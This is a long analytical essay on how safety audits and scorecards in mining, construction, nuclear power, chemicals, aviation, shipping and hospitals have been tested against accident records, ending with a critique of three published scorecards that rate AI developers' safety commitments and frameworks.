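Smaller studies have often looked encouraging. Uusitalo and Mattila (1989) used the oldest audit in Bigelow and Robson's review at eleven companies in two industries. In each industry, they compared low-accident with high-accident companies on the audit's five sections. The low-accident companies scored better in seven of the ten comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, they would do at least this well 17% of the time. The comparisons also aren't independent, because each company appears in five of them.

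The trial audit in Ontario mines attempted to measure the "internal responsibility system", the principle that everyone from miners to directors looks after safety as part of their own job. The audit team gave 267 people at six mines a list of 13 statements about this system, according to a report published by the Government of Ontario. Ticking any of the eight correct statements added 12.5% to a person's score, and ticking any of the five wrong ones subtracted 20%. At four of the mines, respondents also said how strongly they agreed that the system was working in their workplace. The team multiplied the two scores and compared the miners' results with each mine's rate of injuries needing medical treatment.

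The team reported a "remarkably good relationship", significant at the 1% level. If the test used one average per mine, the correlation across the four mines must have been stronger than −0.99. But four mines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a meaningless score would rank them perfectly 4% of the time. If the test used individual miners' answers, it wrongly treated miners at the same mine as independent cases.

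The team also averaged nine indicators for each of the six mines, and again found that higher scores went with fewer injuries. The indicators counted equally but had between 4 and 45 questions each, so a question in the shortest indicator had about eleven times the weight of one in the longest.

The injury records ran from 1997 to April 2000, so most of the injuries happened before the audit. The team also looked at injuries that led to lost working time, but found the correlations less obvious and relied mainly on medical injuries.

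After seeing these results, the team recommended changing the questionnaire, including dropping questions that contributed little to the correlation with safety performance. This is a reasonable way to get ideas for a second version, but it uses the outcomes to choose the questions. Even if none of the 186 questions across the nine indicators were related to injuries, about 29 would correlate with the six mines' records at 0.5 or better in the expected direction by chance.

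The team recommended another round of testing, but the project had no time for it. The steering committee then adopted some of the changes and added new questions. The team warned that without auditing more mines, nobody could know whether the revised questionnaire worked better.

A later tool was tested on far more respondents but even fewer mines. The Institute for Work & Health's *Evaluating an internal responsibility system audit tool for Ontario's mining sector* describes a project completed in 2017 that piloted a survey and audit in five underground mines. The researchers used over 1,500 survey responses to test reliability, and compared the mines' scores with their injury and illness claims to test validity. That many responses can give a precise average for each mine, but the comparison with claims still has only five data points, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88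 to be significant at the 5% level.

### Auditors who disagree

Inconsistent scoring could explain some of the failures to find a link between audit scores and injury records. Robson and Bigelow (2010), in *Measurement properties of occupational health and safety management audits*, found 17 audit methods in the research literature. Researchers had formally tested agreement between auditors for only three of them, and agreement was often unacceptably low.

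Kuusisto (2000), whose work Bigelow and Robson describe, compared his ratings with those of local company evaluators at six American workplaces. He used a slightly modified version of the audit from Uusitalo and Mattila's study. Weighted kappa ranged from −0.03 to 0.46, so at worst the two raters agreed no better than chance. At three Finnish companies, he compared his ratings with those of safety students he taught, and kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.83. Shared training seems to help, but agreement still depended on the student and the workplace.

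Kuusisto then wrote a new 55-item audit and revised it after a first trial. At another company, his agreement with four members of staff ranged from 0.38 with the employees' safety representative to 0.58 with the managing director. Two careful raters may still see different things, because a manager knows what the procedures say and a safety representative hears when people ignore them.

Differences between auditors weaken any correlation with audit scores. If they account for half the variance in scores, every correlation is multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. This would reduce Workwell's correlation from −0.13 to about −0.1. That is still more than three times the random error with 1,240 firms, so inconsistent auditors alone probably don't explain Workwell's result.

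### Scoring the paperwork

Auditors can also agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. In the mining version of the International Safety Rating, a mine could earn 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for workers following the rules while the auditors watched. Eisner and Leger also complained that the audit covered minor hazards in detail and completely overlooked major ones.

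Newer audits still give credit for documents. The British Columbia Construction Safety Alliance runs the province's COR programme for construction. Its *COR® Auditor Resource Guide* (2025) tells auditors to verify that the company has a written health and safety policy, which they mark yes or no. Where an item concerns many records, auditors must find at least 80% of them. These clear rules should help auditors agree. Auditors can also observe the work and interview people, which may show them whether anyone follows the documents.

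Hedlund describes a fatal accident at a Swedish plant soon after DNV, a certification company, had certified its management system. Labour inspectors blamed systematic management mistakes. DNV replied that it had certified only that a management system existed, not that the plant had put it into practice. In 2012, a textile factory in Karachi burned down, killing at least 262 workers. The factory had locked exits and barred windows, but it had received a certificate covering health and safety three weeks earlier. Two cases are too few to tell how often certificates are misleading.

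An audit can also leave out practices that matter. *Something might be missing from OHS audits* (Robson, Macdonald and colleagues, 2010) compared five Ontario audits with a Canadian management standard, split into 163 pieces of content. On average, the audits fully covered 34% of the pieces, partly covered 40% and missed 26%. The biggest gap was in whether firms audit themselves. Many of the missing pieces concern documents and reviews, so adding them might make the audits more bureaucratic.

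If Workwell mainly measured paperwork, that would explain why its items fitted together so well without predicting claims. The results don't prove this. A direct test would score the same firms separately on their documents and on what auditors see on site, and compare how well each score predicts later injuries.

### Preparing for an audit that pays

Employers have a financial reason to score well. In British Columbia, those who obtain the certificate are eligible for an incentive payment, according to BCCSA's *COR FAQs*. Energy Safety Canada's *2025 WSBC COR Program Report* records about $3.1 million in such payments for 2024.

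Firms prepare for their audits. BCCSA Magazine's *Where are they now* (2016) describes a company whose staff studied for their COR audit, including some who hadn't "cracked a book" for over 20 years. Workers at one of its sites were disappointed that the auditors weren't coming. The company scored 95% on one component. Studying may have taught the workers something that keeps them safe, but the score describes the company when it is best prepared, and injuries happen all year. McLeod and colleagues suggest that the audit may work better in manufacturing because conditions there are stable, so what auditors see is closer to normal practice.

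Some companies may also hide safety problems from auditors. In Hedlund's survey of NOSA-rated companies, 72% disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from an auditor if they wanted to. Those who thought they could were more likely to admit that safety becomes a lower priority when they are busy. Their star ratings were not significantly lower than other companies', which gives some credibility to their claim that they could hide an issue.

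Financial incentives can distort injury records as well as audit scores. Certified firms in Alberta can get up to 20% off their compensation premiums if they bring claim costs below a predicted target. They can reduce these costs by giving injured workers lighter duties so that they don't miss work. McLeod and colleagues found that certified firms had 14% fewer lost-time injuries than similar uncertified firms, but only 3% fewer when the count included injuries that led to modified duties. They think some of the fall in lost-time injuries came from firms assigning modified duties. The Institute for Work & Health reports that certified firms in British Columbia had fewer serious injuries but no fewer claims for health care alone.

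### When accidents change later scores

Comparing scores with injuries from the same period or earlier is risky because an accident can affect the score. Under the NOSA system's rules, the star rating depends on the previous year's incidents. Accidents could also have affected scores in the Ontario mines, where miners who had seen colleagues get hurt had good reason to say that the safety system wasn't working. Either effect would make good scores coincide with few injuries even if the scores could not predict the next accident.

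Injuries can also influence audit scores. WorkSafeBC, British Columbia's workers' compensation agency, shortlists certified employers for an audit quality check if they meet criteria such as a high injury rate. If a firm improves its safety system after an accident or before such a check, a bad injury record will be followed by a good score. A comparison of the two will then understate how well scores predict injuries, or even suggest that firms with higher scores have more injuries.

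Firms can also be missing from the data for some years. About a third of the companies in Hedlund's sample lacked a full three-year audit history, and some had skipped the audit in a year when someone died. Hedlund describes a safety officer who concealed the deaths of two contractors from NOSA's auditors by letting the company's rating lapse until the deaths were more than a year old.

A rating that does predict accidents can look useless if companies leave the programme after an accident and take their records with them. Suppose 1,000 low-rated companies have a 2% risk of a fatal accident in a year and 1,000 high-rated ones have a 1% risk. The low-rated group will have about 20 fatal accidents and the high-rated group about 10. If half of the low-rated companies with an accident then leave, both groups will show about 10. Hedlund thinks something like this may explain why three-star companies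 seemed to have fewer deaths than four-star ones. He tried to correct for it by extending ratings into years without an audit, for example by carrying a five-star rating two years forward and one year back. It is safer to record every company's score at the start and follow all of them, including those that later drop out.

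## How scores have been used and tested in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation, shipping and hospitals

Most workplace audits focus on injuries, which a large firm can expect every year. People who run or regulate reactors, chemical plants and airlines also want warning of disasters that few of their organisations will ever have. The scores they use differ widely in what they measure and in what happens to an organisation that scores badly.

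| Score | Who gives it | How the parts combine | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matrix (US reactors) | The regulator | Rules put each plant in one of five columns | Anything from routine inspection to a shutdown order |
| INPO grade (US reactors) | The industry's own institute | Evaluators give one grade from 1 to 4 | Pressure from other nuclear companies |
| Process-safety audits (chemical plants) | Auditors | Ratings adjust the failure rates in a risk estimate | A higher or lower estimated risk |
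| IOSA (airlines) | Auditors accredited by a trade association | The airline must correct every finding | A place on a public register |
| USOAP (national aviation authorities) | The UN's aviation agency | Share of audit questions answered satisfactorily | Follow-up by the agency |
| Paris risk profile (ships) | Port authorities | Points add up to a risk class | Earlier or later inspection |
| Leapfrog grade (US hospitals) | A nonprofit organisation | Weighted measures become a letter from A to F | Patients and insurers can compare hospitals |

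### Ratings of nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assigns every plant to a column of its action matrix each quarter, based on inspection findings and performance indicators such as the number of emergency shutdowns. Plants in the first column receive only routine oversight. The average column in 2010 was 1.29, so at least 71% of sites must have been in the first column.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry funds, rates the same plants separately. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes this as self-regulation through peer review. Nuclear companies helped to write INPO's criteria, committed to meeting them and gave it the authority to press them for changes, because they recognised that what one company does affects all the others. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, describes an evaluation in which 20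 people followed jobs at the Nine Mile Point plant for two weeks. They found five strengths and two areas for improvement. The plant had a grade of 2 at the time, and the hope was for a 1, the best grade.

INPO doesn't publish its grades, so outsiders can't easily check whether plants with a 3 or 4 go on to have more trouble.

Early research for the NRC tried to predict performance from how a nuclear company was organised. The results were mixed, according to a review of safety-culture research by the NRC. Plants with more levels of management had more hardware failures and lower reliability, but seemed to comply better with regulations. A scorecard item on management levels would therefore need to be scored one way to predict reliability and the opposite way to predict compliance. Operators' examination scores had no significant correlation with the number of reported events caused by staff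 errors, although they seem an obvious item to include.

The other main approach was to survey staff. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a scale designed to measure safety culture at one plant failed to distinguish between groups of staff who should have differed. The scale therefore failed a test of construct validity before anyone had compared it with events.

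### The 63-site survey

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a much larger test. Koves worked at INPO, and Morrow and Barnes at the NRC, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely get. In the summer of 2010, INPO invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take a survey. It got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of the country's operating sites.

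Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers cut the list from 110 statements to 60 by removing unclear, unrelated or repetitive ones. They based these cuts on the answers alone, not on how well the statements matched the plants' performance. They used each site's average as its score.

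They then compared the scores with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and 2011. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Measure | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
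| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings with a wider cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Of these, findings on human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Of these, findings on identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Recurring themes that the plant was slow to address | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Column in the action matrix | −0.23 | −0.30* |
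| Rate of staff accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are significant, when chance alone would produce about one, but the eleven outcomes overlap. Two rows are subsets of another, the recurring themes come from the same inspection findings, and those findings also help determine a plant's column. The findings with a wider cause partly reflect the inspectors' own view of the plant's culture, so a correlation with the survey may only show that staff and inspectors see the same problems.

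The shutdowns, impurities and lost power depend less on anyone's opinion, and the survey score correlated significantly with all three in the following year. The link with shutdowns could be very weak, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.49 to −0.02. There is stronger evidence of a link with impurities, where the interval runs from −0.63 to −0.23.

Random error in the scores also slightly weakens the correlations. With an average of 46 respondents per site, about 27% of the variation in scores between sites came from differences between respondents. Correcting for this would make each correlation about 17% stronger.

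Morrow and colleagues describe the same-year links as generally stronger than the next-year ones, which is true of their follow-up regressions but not of the overall score. The overall score's average correlation was −0.26 in the same year and −0.27 in the next. The regressions used nine factors from the survey, such as management commitment and training quality, and fitted a weight to each. They explained 48% of the variation in the next year's allegations, but only 8 to 27% for the other ten measures. Nine factors unrelated to performance would explain about 15% (9/62) on average, and the regressions explained less than that for four of the eleven measures.

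The factors also overlap so much that their separate fitted weights mean little. Sites where staff thought safety had priority over production had slightly fewer allegations the next year (correlation −0.21), but the regression gave that factor a weight of +0.53, as if prioritising safety led to more allegations. This overlap is another argument for the plain average.

The study didn't adjust for the previous year's performance. If worn equipment caused many shutdowns at a site in 2010, staff may have rated the site poorly because of them, and the same equipment may have caused more shutdowns in 2011. The survey would then predict shutdowns without adding anything to what the NRC could learn from its own records.

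None of the eleven measures is a nuclear accident, and the only one that measures harm to workers had no significant link with the score in either year. An inspector who looked only at staff injuries would have missed the results for the other ten measures, much as BP missed the warning signs at Texas City. Morrow and colleagues decline to set a cut-off for a "healthy" culture, and point out that organisations with quite different cultures may be equally safe.

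### Chemical plants and oil platforms

The NRC review points out that some kinds of accident in the chemical industry are common enough for valid statistics. Donald and Canter surveyed staff at ten plants owned by one company. They measured ten attitudes, such as how satisfied staff were with their managers' approach to safety, and nine of them correlated significantly with accident rates.

The accident rates came from the same questionnaire, so a resentful employee might both criticise managers and remember more accidents. Lee's study of the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant has the same weakness. It used 172 statements and found that 16 of 19 attitudes correlated with accidents that respondents said had kept them off work for at least three days. As all the respondents worked at one site, the result can't show that organisations with better attitudes have fewer accidents.

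Results from oil platforms are less clear. Morrow and colleagues describe a study by Mearns and colleagues that compared safety surveys with accident and incident rates at 13 offshore installations. The correlations were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With 13 installations, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and few correlations in this field are that strong.

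Tripod Delta, a method developed for the oil company Shell, takes its checklist items from past accidents. Its designers sorted the underlying causes into 11 "general failure types", including poor procedures, inadequate training and conflicting goals. Staff answer questions on each type, and the site gets 11 separate scores instead of a total. Separate scores suit managers who want to know what to fix first, but they make the method harder to validate, because researchers testing it against accidents would have to decide in advance how to combine them. The researchers would also have to use accidents that were not used to define the types.

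Other audits feed into a quantitative risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of a plant's parts to estimate how often the plant will have a serious accident. Hurst and colleagues developed one such audit, PRIMA, after analysing accidents in which a substance escaped containment. It covers eight areas, such as the supervision of maintenance, at five levels, from the reliability of the equipment to the climate in which the company operates.

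In a made-up example of such an adjustment, industry records show one large leak per 1,000 vessels a year. An analyst might multiply that rate by 5 for plants with the worst audit results and divide it by 5 for those with the best, giving rates of 5 and 0.2 per 1,000. The estimated risk then differs by a factor of 25 between the worst and best audit results.

This is a much stronger claim than a ranking, because it requires the badly run plants to leak about 25 times as often, not just more often. Hale and colleagues, whose work the NRC review also covers, objected that nobody had enough data to justify adjusting the failure rates of hardware and people based on observations of managers.

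Someone could collect enough data to test the adjustment for common leaks. If the inspector followed 50 plants in each group for five years, and each plant had ten vessels, the adjusted rates would predict 12.5 leaks in the badly rated group and 0.5 in the other. For a catastrophic rupture that is 100 times rarer, they would predict 0.125 and 0.005, so both groups would probably have none whether or not the adjustment was right.

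### Audits of airlines and aviation authorities

The trade association IATA runs IOSA, the main international audit of airlines. An airline must correct every finding to get on the register, so in effect every item is must-pass and registered airlines have no total scores to compare. Researchers can therefore test only whether airlines on the register have fewer accidents than airlines off it.

Safer airlines may be more likely to join, just as safer Danish workplaces were more likely to seek certificates. Comparing airlines before and after they join would help show whether the audit itself prevents accidents. If 100 airlines each made 100,000 flights a year and had one accident per million flights, they would have about 50 accidents in the five years before joining. If the rate then halved, they would have about 25 in the next five years, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst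 would still have to subtract any improvement over the same years among airlines that didn't join.

USOAP audits states' oversight of aviation instead of individual airlines. This largely avoids self-selection, but rich countries may have better regulators, newer aircraft and better airports, and any of these could explain a lower accident rate. A state's score is also a poor guide to differences between its airlines.

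Culture is harder to audit. In 2020, a US government watchdog criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for giving its inspectors no guidance on evaluating an airline's safety culture. According to the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), the FAA's safety office decided that surveys, workshops and interviews at every airline would take too many resources. Its researchers instead revised the existing inspection forms to prompt inspectors to record concerns about culture under seven headings. The report says this may be enough to pick up surface signs of a weak culture.

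The FAA's safety office also surveys its own staff. Its first survey, in 2022, used a general questionnaire on organisational culture and got a 30% response rate. The second had a pool of more than 80 questions on ten safety traits, but each person got only 20, two chosen at random for each trait, so that most could finish in under eight minutes. The response rate rose to 37%, still below the 70% or more in the NRC's surveys of its staff.

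When the response rate is low, the views of most employees are unknown. If 80% of the 37% who responded said they could raise concerns freely, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on what the others think. Those extremes are unlikely, but employees who fear retaliation have a reason not to reply.

Aviation regulators also describe safety culture as a ladder with five stages, from "pathological" to "generative". The National Academies committee says that the ladder is not a predictive model, that organisations can slip back down, and that parts of one organisation can be at different stages. These are reasons not to treat the stages as a score out of five. The committee also repeats an earlier report's view that survey metrics are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". On this view, the main benefit of a survey is that it gets managers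 and staff talking, which it could do even if its scores did not predict accidents.

### The points system for ships

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, port authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships and can detain one until its owner fixes serious defects. They use points to decide which ships to inspect first. A ship can get points for factors including its type, age, flag, operating company and past detentions. A ship with five or more points is high-risk and is due for inspection about every six months. A standard-risk ship is due about once a year, and a low-risk ship every two to three years.

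Few of these items are safety practices, but the profile has a clear purpose. Port inspections also provide large samples, which aren't available for reactors. If inspectors detained 6% of 1,000 high-risk ships and 3% of 1,000 others, the difference would be more than three times its standard error.

The profile also affects how often inspectors visit a ship, so a profile with no predictive value can seem to work. Suppose every inspection has a 4% chance of ending in a detention, whatever the ship's risk level. A high-risk ship inspected twice a year has a 7.8% chance of at least one detention that year. A low-risk ship inspected once every 30 months has a chance of about 1.6% in an average year. Judged by these annual figures, high-risk ships would appear nearly five times as dangerous as low-risk ships, even though all are equally safe.

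Counting detentions per inspection removes this error, but not the one that arises if inspectors search harder on ships they know are high-risk. A port authority could deal with both by choosing some ships at random and sending inspectors who haven't seen the profile. It should also check whether the full profile predicts detentions better than past detentions alone. Even then, the test would cover detentions and not sinkings or groundings, which are much rarer and which a detention may itself prevent.

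### Hospital grades

The Leapfrog Group gives US hospitals a safety grade from A to F. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* (Badr, Nahle and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of the grade comes from structure and process, such as whether doctors order drugs by computer, and half from outcomes. Hospital administrators supply much of the information through a survey, which Leapfrog checks. Hospitals that don't respond can still get a grade.

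Because the grade already includes outcomes, a fair test would compare only the structure and process half with what happens to later patients.

Badr and colleagues compared the grades of 2,384 hospitals with Medicare's star ratings, which depend mostly on outcomes such as deaths, readmissions and patients' experience. If an A counts as five stars, a B as four and so on, the two ratings matched for 30% of hospitals and differed by at least two levels for 25%. About 24% would match by chance, given how many hospitals got each rating, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.08. Kappa counts a one-level difference as complete disagreement, so the rank correlation of 0.37 is a fairer summary, though it is still weak for two ratings that many patients would expect to mean the same thing.

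The two ratings measure different things over different periods, so this isn't evidence that either is wrong. But the raters also disagreed about which hospitals had left an object inside a surgical patient, a fairly concrete event. Leapfrog recorded 198 such hospitals, and Healthgrades, another rating company, recorded 444. Only 164 appeared on both lists, about a third of the hospitals on either.

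Smith, Yount and Sorra (2017), in *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and Consumer Reports safety scores*, compared a safety culture survey of 140,316 staff at 164 hospitals with the hospitals' safety scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The magazine averages five equally weighted components and deliberately leaves out process measures. Hospitals with a better safety culture had better safety scores, with a standardised coefficient of 0.24 after adjustment for size, ownership and teaching status.

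The components show where this link came from:

| Component of the safety score | Coefficient for staff culture |
|---|---|
| Communication with patients about drugs and discharge | 0.30 |
| Avoiding infections | 0.14 |
| Appropriate use of scans | 0.09 |
| Avoiding readmissions | 0.04 |
| Avoiding deaths | 0.04 |

Only the first is significant. Hospitals where staff report a better culture seem to explain things better to patients, but someone who read only the overall result might think that fewer of their patients die. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 164 of the 419 eligible hospitals let the researchers use their data.

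### The review of 34 culture studies

*The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies, almost all from hospitals. An adverse event is harm caused by care rather than by the illness, such as an infection after surgery or an overdose. In 76% of the studies, better safety culture scores were associated with fewer adverse events.

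This percentage overstates the evidence, because a study could count as a success if any part of the survey correlated with any of the events. A common survey has 12 parts, so six types of event give 72 comparisons. If culture had nothing to do with any of these events and the comparisons were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one significant result in the right direction. The parts of a survey tend to overlap, so the real chance is lower, though still far above the 2.5% for a single comparison.

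The 34 studies aren't independent either. Two used the same survey of 2,073 staff in 44 neonatal units, and two others appear to cover the same 57 Austrian intensive care units. In seven studies, nurses both rated the culture and estimated how often patients had come to harm, and six of these found a link between the two.

Some of the strongest results come from the smallest samples. In a study of seven hospitals in Minnesota, survey scores for teamwork between units had a correlation of −0.96 with infections after colon surgery. With so few hospitals and 12 parts of the survey tested, the true correlation is probably weaker.

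Only five studies measured events entirely after the survey. All five found some link, but not always in the expected direction. In one, units where staff felt supported by management reported more patient falls, which could mean that more patients fell or that staff were better at reporting falls. In another, teams with more burnout had fewer incidents. The largest of the five compared 91 hospitals and found that those with higher culture scores had fewer complications.

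Deaths are harder to overlook than falls or drug errors. These are the results from studies that tested deaths separately in at least 20 hospitals or units:

| Sample | Were there fewer deaths where culture was better? |
|---|---|
| 56 units in 20 Norwegian hospitals | Yes, within seven days of admission |
| 30 US intensive care units | Only where staff thought better of management |
| 600 US hospitals | Yes, but not after accounting for nurses' working conditions |
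| 171 US hospitals | No |
| 52 US hospitals, surgery | No |
| 49 US hospitals, surgery | No |
| 44 US units for newborn babies | No, in either of two studies |

Among 600 hospitals, those with better culture scores had fewer deaths, but the scores did not help predict deaths once the researchers accounted for conditions such as whether there were enough nurses. Hiring nurses might therefore reduce deaths more than a campaign about culture would.

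The negative results don't rule out a modest effect. Although this study included 57,880 patients, it covered only 52 hospitals, so it could only detect correlations stronger than about 0.27.

Vikan and colleagues rated only seven of the 34 studies as good, and they call for higher-quality prospective studies that follow hospitals over time.

### Why hospitals can run tests that reactors cannot

Adverse events affect about one in ten hospital patients. The hospitals that Badr and colleagues studied discharge an average of 7,754 patients a year, so a typical one could have several hundred adverse events a year. By contrast, a reactor site might run for its whole life without a serious accident.

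The difference matters because luck has much more influence on rare outcomes. If each organisation has n chances for an event whose average probability is p, luck contributes roughly p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the observed rates. The rest comes from real differences in risk, which are all that a scorecard can predict.

The next table uses invented figures. In this example, the standard deviation of organisations' true risks is a fifth of the average risk, and scorecard results have a correlation of 0.5 with true risk. The last column gives the number of organisations needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

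| Outcome | Chances observed | Variation due to real differences | Organisations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complication, 10% of patients | 1,000 patients | 82% | 36 |
| Death, 2% of patients | 1,000 patients | 45% | 68 |
| Fatal plant accident, 2% in two years | One two-year window | 0.08% | About 38,000 |
| Reactor core damage, 1 in 10,000 a year | One year | 0.0004% | About 8 million |

If a scorecard worked equally well in all four rows, validating it would take a few dozen hospitals, but more reactors than the world will ever build. Following each reactor for decades would help only a little, because results from different years at the same site are not independent.

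Starting from known failures saves a lot of scoring, but the inspector would still need many failures. About 770 of 38,000 chemical companies would have a fatal accident, and the inspector would need to score nearly all of them, plus many comparison cases. The number of failures needed falls quickly as companies differ more in risk, and about 30 would be enough if true risks varied five times as much. With six failures, the inspector could therefore detect only a scorecard that separates very dangerous companies from very safe ones.

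People who run reactors can look for events that could lead to a disaster but happen more often than disasters do. The NRC review describes a US national laboratory's study of 35 events at nuclear plants. For 20 of them, analysts used probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how failures combine, to estimate how likely each event had been to lead to reactor core damage. The estimates ranged from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 190.

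An inspector could add up these probabilities for each plant and test a scorecard against the totals. That would be fairer than counting events, since one serious event could outweigh a thousand trivial ones, and a plant wouldn't look dangerous just because it reported everything. But errors in the model would carry over into the total. If the model had left out a wave higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi, the plant could have had a very low total the day before the tsunami.

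## How existing scorecards of AI developers are built

Groups that score AI developers cannot send in inspectors, as regulators of reactors and ships can, so they rely mostly on what the companies publish. Three recent scorecards use that evidence in different ways. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the US government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, rated the written safety policies of 12 companies. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects experts' grades for nine companies.

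| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 30, scored yes or no | 65, scored from 0 to 100% | 37, not scored separately |
| Weights | Equal | Chosen by the researchers, within four equal dimensions | Left to each expert, within six equal domains |
| Evidence | Company disclosures up to the end of 2024 | Published safety frameworks | Public information and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 |
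| What the score measures | Disclosure | Written commitments | Expert opinion of practice |

### Thirty points for disclosure

The White House commitments include testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Their wording was too loose to score, so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 excerpts and wrote a rule for each. For example, a company "empowers" its trust and safety team if it names such a team and its documents show that the team has adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned this point.

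Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and gave a source and a quotation for each score. They ignored leaks and news reports. A score of 0 therefore means that they found no company document with enough evidence of the practice, whether or not the company follows it. The inspector in the invented example would code many of these items as "unknown".

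The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial. If each scorer awarded points about 53% of the time, the average rate in the final scores, they would agree on about 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.51, below the usual target of 0.70. All the researchers discussed the other 117 scores until they agreed. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments.

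OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple came last with 4 (13%). Apple's score is low partly because of how the researchers treated indicators that don't apply to a company. Four indicators are about marking or detecting AI-generated images and audio. The eight companies that make no image or audio models got full marks on them, while Apple, which does make such models, got none. Apple would have scored 8 points if it made no such models. Leaving out indicators that don't apply would be fairer. A company with 11 of 30 points (37%), four of them from indicators that don't apply, would then have 7 of 26 (27%).

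Some indicators can't affect the ranking because every company scores the same on them. All 16 companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also reported their models' capabilities, which helps to sell the models. None earned the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eleven companies got 0 of 3 points. The paper gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another; the individual company scores it reports fit 17%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that publishing every detail of a company's security could weaken it. They also note that the companies mostly did not promise to publish evidence of compliance, so a company could keep its promises and still score badly.

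A company could also score well on a commitment while acting against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them, because the commitments gave no standard for weighing the two.

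### Sixty-five criteria for written commitments

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer describes how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria for scoring these frameworks from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

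The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them, and gave a quarter of the total to each of four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, which helps explain the low scores. A company that copied its peers' best-scoring provision on every criterion would still get only 54%.

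Weighting the dimensions equally partly determines the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but without governance they tie at about 23%. A one-point lead also means little when raters must choose between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) for a passage. One researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. The review should catch mistakes, but the reviewers worked from existing scores, so it doesn't show how closely independent raters would agree. Outsiders can rescore the frameworks using the published quotations and reasons.

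Stelling and colleagues say that companies' documents may not match their practices. xAI scored 75% on committing to publish its risk assessments, although it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results. Conversely, the score of a company with good internal practices and a thin framework would understate its practices. The criteria also check whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to detect any danger.

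G42, which builds less capable models than the leading companies, came third with 24%. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Even if the scoring was fair, advice from the people who set the criteria could raise a company's score more than it improves its safety.

Frameworks also change. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The new version no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. SaferAI has kept updating its ratings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes a July 2025 edition that also had 65 criteria, and the Future of Life Institute dates the latest update to July 2026.

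### Seven experts and six domains

For the Summer 2026 index, staff at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies replied. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains that matched their expertise. Grades run from A+ (4.3) to F (0). A company's score in each domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

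The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators. One might base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers. This lets them respond to evidence that a checklist would miss, but readers can't tell from a published grade which evidence counted. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the experts agreed. They sometimes disagreed. Where there was no sign of a whistleblowing policy, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation.

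Comparisons between domains are also less reliable than comparisons within one, because different experts graded different domains. The index describes existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, as the industry's weakest domain. That may be right, but stricter graders in that domain would produce the same pattern.

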